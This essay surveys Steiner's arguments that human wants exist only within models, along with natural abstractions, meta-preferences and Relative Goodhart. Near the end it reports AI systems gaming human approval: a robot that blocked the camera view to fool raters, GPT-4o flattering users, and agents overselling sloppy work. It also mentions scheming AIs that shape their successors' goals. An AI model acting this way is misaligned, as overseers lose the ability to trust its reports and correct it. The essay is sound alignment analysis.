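The commenter also asked what Steiner could mean by calling it "bad" to build an AI that assumes people are agents, if nobody really wants anything. Steiner meant bad by the standards of ordinary wants, as Steiner was modelling them at that moment. The commenter might reply that the AI could then find that model and treat it as the privileged one. Steiner answered that people use several models of themselves, all vague and fallible, so the result would not be unique. Seeing which train line someone takes wouldn't help either, because "Whatever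 I do is what I wanted to do" is no use to someone still choosing.

The two ended up closer than they had seemed. The commenter agreed that nobody could read a person's wants directly off their physical state, at least without a lot more psychology and philosophy, but thought most of the remaining problems were manageable. If wants change over time, the AI can go by what the person wants now. If the brain weighs several models against each other, researchers can find out how and decide whether they approve. The commenter was more worried that models of wanting work only in a limited range of situations, which is close to Alexander's point about the trains. Steiner accepted that an AI could do something like this, but did not want to call the result what a person "really" wants, because that makes the job sound like translation when somebody still has to decide how to model the person.

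Another commenter challenged the comparison with a thermostat in step 4. They quoted an older exchange in which the user steven0461 said that people care about what they "actually want" because they have extra structure that a simple robot lacks. Wei Dai, another participant, summed this up by saying that our actual values come from our being philosophers, not from our being consequentialists, who choose actions by their results. People can examine their own desires, so on this view a good model of those desires must include introspection.

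Steiner mostly agreed. There is a real difference, since a person in the heroin example might be horrified by the craving, while a thermostat has no such reaction to its vents. But Steiner pointed out that introspection is better at producing talk than at producing a utility function. There is also no separate object in the brain that does the introspecting. Dividing a mind into parts, one of which "really wants" things, is another modelling choice, and different choices give different answers. The commenter replied that learning from what people say about hypothetical choices seems no harder than learning from their actual choices. Steiner hoped so, but thought it would require modelling speech and other behaviour together, and did not yet understand how to do that.

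A third objection was that Alexander's essay gives a new name to a familiar problem in machine learning, distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike those it was trained on. The commenter suspected that many problems in AI safety come down to it. Steiner agreed, and said that the essay describes how humans themselves aren't robust to distributional shift. That makes the problem harder than usual. When an image classifier fails on photographs taken at night, people can still tell it which ones show dogs, but if people's own concepts fail past West Oakland, there may be nobody who can supply the right labels.

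### Is one description privileged after all?

Later writers have continued to argue about step 5. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr supports it, concluding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that the same is true of whether anything is anything. If Worley is right, dependence on an observer can't be the whole difficulty, since few people worry about whether an AI will learn what a chair is. Wants are harder to learn because competing descriptions of a person can imply very different actions.

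The main alternative to Steiner's view is that the world itself makes some descriptions better than others. A natural abstraction is a concept so useful and easy to learn that almost any intelligent system would have it. If "human values" were one, an AI would learn much the same concept as people do, and programmers would only have to indicate which concept they meant. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, a researcher who has worked on this idea, discusses *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It is easy to describe the bacterium as having a goal, but researchers model it as a simple dynamical system with a few feedback loops, and they have no way to recover a goal from those dynamics. A general method for doing so would be strong evidence against step 5, because it would derive wants from physical facts without relying on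 human judgment.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction, one could build a system that observed the same world through different senses and did not form that abstraction. For example, a system that cannot detect colour won't learn "blue". This supports Steiner, although an AI that learns from human text and photographs shares more of our point of view than a colour-blind sensor.

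Steiner's own objection, in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), a series of short posts, was that there may be too many natural abstractions. People have many ways of talking about people, and several of them contain something called "human values". If one of these concepts is natural, the others probably are too, and there may even be a continuum of them. This position is milder than the 2019 one because it allows that the structure of the world could greatly narrow the choice of concept, though programmers would still need careful examples to separate the right concept from similar ones.

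*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if efficient learning systems favour it more strongly and if it is easier to locate in their models of the world. The post's tentative guess is that the most natural concept here is a minimal model of the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. One reader asked what anyone could use such a model for, and was told, without an argument, that it would be a safe target for an AI to optimise. The minimal model captures what the different accounts of human values have in common, the shared stretch of track in Alexander's comparison. So even if this reply is right about step 5, it doesn't tell an AI what to do where those accounts diverge.

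Some people think the question can wait. One argument in *Don't use the phrase "human values"* is that the choice of values is a side issue, and that nearly all of the technical problem is how to point a mind at anything at all. A commenter on Steiner's post about abstractions similarly thought it would be enough if an AI could carry out one technical task without strange side effects and then shut down safely. This would avoid much of the trouble at the extremes, but not the strawberry problem, since "strange side effects" is also a human concept.

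### Norms and reasons in place of a utility function

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a conclusion much like step 6 by a different route. It criticises the assumption that people roughly maximise a utility function, and argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Someone may be unable to rank two options because their merits can't be compared on a common scale. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so the paper argues that AI systems should learn reward functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to put everything on one scale.

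For everything else, they propose to align an AI with the norms of its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those norms. This proposal doesn't require step 5. A person could have definite values that a utility function fails to capture. The proposal reduces how much an AI has to determine about any one person, because an assistant can follow agreed limits without a complete theory of what its user wants. But an AI in a new situation would still have to interpret "good assistant", and people who agreed on the easy cases might not agree on the new one.

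*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) presents the clearest challenge to step 3. It starts from the fact that people have many preferences they never get the chance to show. You can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, even if you have never seen the cousin near one, because you can infer it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy.

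In the paper's main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can record that Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated, but not that the reason is to avoid flu. An IRL system might even conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx instead calculates the value of an outcome o from its effects:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome o for its own sake. Each Impact term is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of some further outcome xᵢ. To take invented numbers, suppose Miriam scores having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The expected value rises from −10 to −4, so the vaccine is worth 6. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

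A model like this can extend to new environments and still describe what people want. It could explain the switch from fruit to Doritos by a lasting desire for tasty food and a new belief about where to find it, which counts against the claim that every repair makes a model more mechanical. De Font-Reaulx also argues that an AI could use this structure to infer that people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy so much else that they value. This is plausible and somewhat reassuring, but catastrophes are bad under almost every moral system, and it is much harder to infer which utopia people would choose.

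Heroin is also a harder case than Doritos, because it acts on the system that makes things feel valuable, not just on beliefs about how to get what someone already values. The AI therefore has to decide whether r(o) should come from the person before the drug or after it. De Font-Reaulx leaves a similar question open about someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it does them almost no harm. An AI that knew how this person's values fit together could predict that they will smoke now and that they would stop if they knew the risks. Someone would still have to decide which of those choices the AI should help with.

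## Preferences about preferences, and the path to "Reducing Goodhart"

If a person's wants exist only within a model of that person, an AI that learns those wants has to pick a model. Steiner's 2019 posts left open which one. In February 2020, in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, Steiner answered that the AI should use the model people themselves think is best.

That answer relies on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. The usual example is a smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes. One AI might model the smoker as someone who loves cigarettes, and another as an addict. Both can predict the same purchases, but only the second has a reason to help the smoker quit.

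### A tower of models

To find out which model people think is best, an AI has to consult their opinions, which it can only find in a model of people. To choose that model, it has to consult people's opinions about models of their opinions, and so on without end. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a similar regress in which a system that judges one supposedly final value against another seems to need a further standard to judge by.

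People deal with a tower like this whenever they communicate, and Steiner hoped to learn from how they do it. The philosopher Paul Grice explained communication as action based on what each person expects the other to work out. Suppose an oncoming driver flashes their headlights to tell you to check yours. The driver isn't counting on a reflex that makes people check their lights when they see a flash. They expect you to work out why they did it, and Steiner counts four layers in this:

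1. The driver thinks your lights need checking, so they flash theirs.
2. You know that this is why they are flashing.
3. The driver knows that you will read the flash this way.
4. You know that the driver is flashing because they expect you to take it as a sign of what they think.

Someone who could reason only at the first layer would have to treat other people as machines that respond to stimuli. In principle the layers continue without end, but Steiner quotes Daniel Dennett's guess that most people can keep track of only five or six. People rarely need that many. Each layer can leave out some of the detail below it, so by the fourth layer it may not matter that the first described a driver only crudely.

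Steiner wanted value learning to work like this, but saw a flaw in the analogy. When you interpret the headlights, you hold the whole tower in your head, and each deeper layer is a smaller model inside the one above. With meta-preferences, the person who has a preference seems to sit inside a larger person who judges that preference, and that person sits inside a larger one still, so the models get bigger at every step.

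### Two ways to stop the regress

If people compute a finite number of levels, the AI could copy all of them exactly, but value learning would then aim at perfect imitation of people, which Steiner considered absurd. In a follow-up post, Steiner described two alternatives.

In the generator view, each level of preferences is the source of the level below. Because the same mind produces every level, the AI can look for a model of a person who would approve of being modeled that way. If F(M) is how the person described by model M would want the AI to model them, the AI is looking for a fixed point, where F(M) = M.

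This view is attractive because nobody has to decide how many levels to include or bring in an outside standard. At a fixed point, asking the person once more gives the same answer. Steiner thought there was a very good case for the view, and saw it as the natural end point of research on AIs that imitate people and then build on the imitation.

But self-approval is easy to achieve, since a model of someone who is happy with any description of themselves approves of itself. Steiner therefore wanted a fixed point that also stays close to real people and agrees with them on easy cases. But real people are inconsistent and can't hold a complete model of themselves in mind. At best they endorse general principles, which don't settle every case and might change from day to day. Steiner worried that anything able to approve or reject whole models of human preferences would be so unlike a person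 that something "even more inhuman" might be going on inside it.

Steiner preferred the patch view, in which the higher levels are quickly shrinking corrections to ordinary preferences. As an invented example, suppose the first correction changes the weight the AI gives to cigarettes by 5 points, and each later correction is at most a fifth the size of the one before. The corrections after the second then add up to at most 0.25 points, so the AI can stop after the second. The levels can also be different parts of a patchwork, and don't have to come from one coherent agent.

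Steiner illustrated this with the earlier scheme for giving an AI its goals in English. If you ask such a system for what humans would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, it activates a slightly different internal representation than if you ask for what they want. It doesn't simulate anyone becoming wiser. Similarly, when people ask what a better person would do, they use ideas they already have of what better people are like.

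This takes little computation, and it tolerates inconsistency because small contradictions have only small effects. But Steiner admitted that where people are in strong conflict, the opposing pulls might cancel out and leave no answer. The AI's idea of self-improvement might also be alien, and programmers might still have to simulate real reflection. Nothing guarantees that the corrections shrink, either, since someone can change more when reconsidering their principles than they did when reconsidering their habits.

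In a related discussion, one commenter doubted that most people have more than two levels of preference. A person who worries about global warming and dislikes nuclear power will often settle the conflict by feeling and social pressure rather than by a principle for resolving conflicts. Another commenter reported a different experience. If most people do have at most two levels, that supports the patch view, since there are few higher levels to correct for and little for a fixed point to capture.

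### Lakes, oceans and sudden jumps

In June 2020 Steiner gave a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, about where people would end up if they acted on their meta-preferences. He began with the example of a smoker, since even "this smoker wants to quit" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the smoker would take a pill that stopped them from smoking, that they have certain feelings about quitting and talk in certain ways, or that they would change the code of a superhuman AI so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner saw a shared pattern in these meanings but no shared essence. One can also be true without another, since someone can talk about quitting every day and still refuse the pill.

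Acting on a meta-preference can change the meta-preferences that guide the next step. Steiner compared this process to water flowing downhill. If the water stops in a nearby lake, the person is still human, with some updated preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. If it flows down the Mississippi and out to sea, the person ends up in a dull state that many quite different agents would also reach, and that reflects almost nothing about where they started. Both the generator view and the patch view need the process to stop nearby, the first at a fixed point close to the person and the second after a short run of corrections.

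But people can change suddenly, and then it is unclear which end points are nearby. Steiner suggested describing people by a large number of abstract features. Neural networks that represent faces this way can turn one face into another through a series of recognisable faces, so a sudden change in a person might also follow a smooth path through those features. Steiner thought this was plausible but expected to keep finding problems with it.

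Ben Pace, who was running the questions, wanted examples beyond addiction. Pace said people also try to become more agreeable or more disagreeable, and this can change their values in ways they didn't expect and don't always notice in time to correct. Ruben Bloom asked whether the smoker could be treated as several sub-agents, including one that likes smoking and one that doesn't. Steiner could imagine a parliament in which the sub-agents' shares of the vote changed gradually, but sudden jumps would be a problem there too.

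Daniel Kokotajlo didn't think the jumps were a serious problem. He argued that you could still say the ocean is probably bad, or decide that a state one jump away is close and therefore not so bad. Steiner more or less agreed with the first point but resisted the second, because "distance is exactly the problem". A single decision can turn someone into a person they would now find horrifying, so the number of jumps is a poor measure of how much of the original person remains.

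### Goodhart's law without true values

The sequence *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), which Steiner later rewrote thoroughly, began as an attempt to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but Steiner became convinced that this framing led to nonsense.

Goodhart's law is usually explained with two scales, V, which measures what people really want, and U, a proxy that has correlated with V in the past. A school might use a 100-question test as a proxy for education, but if it does everything it can to raise scores, it will teach those 100 answers and nothing else. Similarly, an AI that learns human values almost perfectly has still learned a U, and if it pursues U hard enough, it will push the world into states where U and V diverge. This makes value learning seem hopeless, but if people have no V, as Steiner had argued since 2019, the law can't be about U diverging from V.

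Steiner calls the usual version of Goodhart's law "Absolute Goodhart", because it compares the AI's values with fixed human ones. In "Relative Goodhart", you can compare a model of human values only with other models. To translate an argument into the relative version, Steiner replaces "proxy" with "one model" and "True Values" with "other models", especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. The law then becomes a warning that pushing the world to be extremely good on one interpretation of human values will often make it bad on others.

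In one of Steiner's examples, an AI looking for the best possible meal has ten models of what you like. Nine of them rate a strange new dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, so an AI that relies on it will serve the dish. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models, which would keep the world in states where reasonable models of people mostly agree. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner adds that there is no indescribable paradise where the models disagree, and that the idea that people have preferences at all breaks down there.

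Steiner overstates the difference when he argues that this caution makes no sense if one of the ten models is true and the AI doesn't know which, since averaging would then be correct. Someone who believed in a true model could also distrust a score of 1,000 out of 10, and could expect the highest of many uncertain estimates to be too high. When a reader asked about this, Steiner accepted something close to it, agreeing that a correction for overestimates would lead an AI to stay near its data. The relative version does more to change the goal, because the AI no longer has to find a single point that it will almost certainly miss. It only has to land somewhere in what Steiner calls a "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to people.

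### What the sequence took from the 2020 posts

Two of the five posts, *Competent Preferences* and *Models Modeling Models*, link back to *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*. Both use meta-preferences where simpler tests fail.

*Competent Preferences* tries to avoid relying on true values by asking which preferences help predict a person's actions. If supposing that you prefer two bananas to one helps predict your actions in many situations, you have a "competent" preference for two. This handles cases where nearly all the evidence points one way. For example, dolphin trainers once rewarded their dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. We can tell that the trainers wanted a clean pool without a theory of value. But competent preferences can conflict, and people sometimes feel that an AI reached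 a result in the wrong way even when they have no competent preference about the result itself. Steiner traces that feeling to meta-preferences.

*Models Modeling Models* uses preferences about preferences to settle conflicts. If you like both dancing and the taste of sugar, you can see that the answer isn't to stay at home eating sugar forever. A very detailed model of you might include that judgment as one more preference, but Steiner doesn't want AIs to model people in the most detailed way, because that leads to conclusions like "the human wants to follow the laws of physics". The AI therefore needs to know how you want it to model you before it can compare any plans.

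Since 2020, Steiner had broadened "meta-preference" to mean any preference about how someone infers preferences, including how other people should model you. He also no longer required meta-preferences to determine one best model. Each could cover a small part of how to model someone, just as a wish to stay healthy covers only a small part of life, and a good model would satisfy many of them, each on its own part. This removed one of the faults he had found in 2020, since people can have an opinion about part of a model of themselves without holding the whole model in mind.

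The regress remained, but Steiner stopped treating it as a reason for alarm. *Goodhart: Endgame* accepts that the approach refers to itself, and that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without any deep justification. The lake and the ocean still serve as a warning that where the AI ends up depends on where it starts. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, because somebody has to tell the AI to learn the values of humans and not, for instance, those of evolution. Even so, two teams with different starting points could build AIs that disagree, and neither team would have a neutral way to show that the other was wrong.

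Steiner's later plan in *New year, new research agenda post* resembles the patch view, though Steiner did not go back to choosing between it and the generator view. In the plan, an AI starts with some rules for scoring models of people and uses them to infer preferences. It then looks at the preferences that concern modelling, such as the smoker's wish for others to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. It adjusts the rules slightly to fit those preferences and runs the process again. Steiner said that several of these steps would need a miracle, and *Goodhart: Endgame* still lists among its unsolved problems how to turn what people say about modelling into changes in the rules.

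### How readers received it

The sequence had a small audience. On the Alignment Forum, its five posts have scores between 11 and 22 and 18 comments between them.

The early version of the opening post listed the choices involved in inferring preferences, such as which physical system to look at and what to do about inconsistencies. One reader replied that this list shows that good values are hard to find, not that there aren't any. The reader also defended the usual version of Goodhart's law as an impossibility result. Such a result is stronger when it assumes as much as possible in the other side's favour, so it makes sense to show that optimisation is dangerous even when true values exist. Steiner accepted that the posts needed to be clearer, and said that their main target was the habit of judging an AI by comparing its results with a person's utility function. The two positions are compatible.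 The usual version of the law works well as a warning, but if every design fails by its standard, it can't help anyone tell a better design from a worse one.

In a comment on *Models Modeling Models*, another reader suggested dropping the talk of models and just saying that people have many preferences that sometimes conflict, as if they were made of sub-agents. Steiner was happy to talk about conflicting preferences, but sub-agents suggest a couple of dozen separate characters who bargain with each other, and Steiner had in mind something more like 10,000 overlapping patterns. Someone torn between saving lives and not killing doesn't agree to push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later.

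A commenter on the last post pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AIs to invent new technology. An AI then can't stay in the region where models agree. Steiner's advice works best against situations an AI seeks out because a model gives them an extreme score, and the commenter agreed that those are a serious problem. In the same exchange, Steiner gave much of the credit for the ideas to Stuart Armstrong, who had also argued that human preferences are underdefined and that people can pick a version that seems good to them. Steiner said the biggest difference was that the sequence doesn't use utility functions, which Armstrong still wanted as the end product.

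### Honest mistakes that people approve of

Steiner has since applied the same concern to AIs trained on human approval. *How to solve deception and still fail* (2023) argues that an AI could learn from plenty of human feedback, never deceive anyone in the narrow sense, and still produce bad plans that people approve of. This is possible, Steiner later wrote, because ethics does not "hit back" when an AI is wrong. Steiner calls honest mistakes that win approval in this way "sycophancy++".

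Stopping AIs from scheming, or secretly working against their developers, would not prevent this, because the AI has nothing to hide. Steiner agreed that if developers had unlimited attempts, scheming would last much longer than honest mistakes, which developers can see and train away. But he doubted that they would have unlimited attempts, since a misaligned AI might help write its successor's goals or persuade people to carry out a plan they can't reverse.

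Flawed ratings shouldn't matter much as long as their errors are random. Neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. If the twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two of them, and the correct label brings the right digit up to three. But if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer becomes the more common label, and collecting more ratings only reinforces the mistake.

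This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Goodhart: Endgame* recounts a well-known experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball by rating its attempts, and were fooled when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera. A second camera would have exposed the error, which is what Steiner means by hitting back, but ethics has no equivalent check. GPT-4o's flattery, which users had rewarded with their ratings, is closer to the case Steiner describes. It also supports the other side, since people noticed and OpenAI withdrew the update.

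The problem should be worst where people are poor judges, and current systems show signs of this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI agents that do sloppy work and oversell it. The author often gives them difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and thinks this makes the behaviour more common and more visible. The evidence consists of the author's and other people's impressions, with no count or comparison group. Overselling is also at least partly a failure of honesty, so these impressions fit Steiner's account but don't distinguish it from ordinary deception.

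*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies a similar argument to AIs that do alignment research. On vague tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval doesn't show that the work is correct, so training on approval isn't enough. Developers would have to train on easier tasks and predict how the AI will generalise, or find better ways to judge the hard ones, such as breaking them into parts. Steiner has made a related point about testing an AI on science first. An AI could do excellent physics and still handle human disagreement badly, because physicists seldom disagree about string theory in the way people disagree about ethics.

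Steiner's preferred remedy is for the AI to treat approval as an observation with several possible explanations, rather than as the goal. If the AI lied to get a thumbs-up, it shouldn't count that thumbs-up as a sign of having done well. To make this distinction, the AI needs a concept of manipulation, which in turn depends on meta-preferences. As *New year, new research agenda post* points out, an AI that assumes nobody can manipulate people will conclude that they love being deceived, because they rate it so highly. Calling something manipulation means rejecting some of the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, and the AI has to learn from people which ones they would reject.
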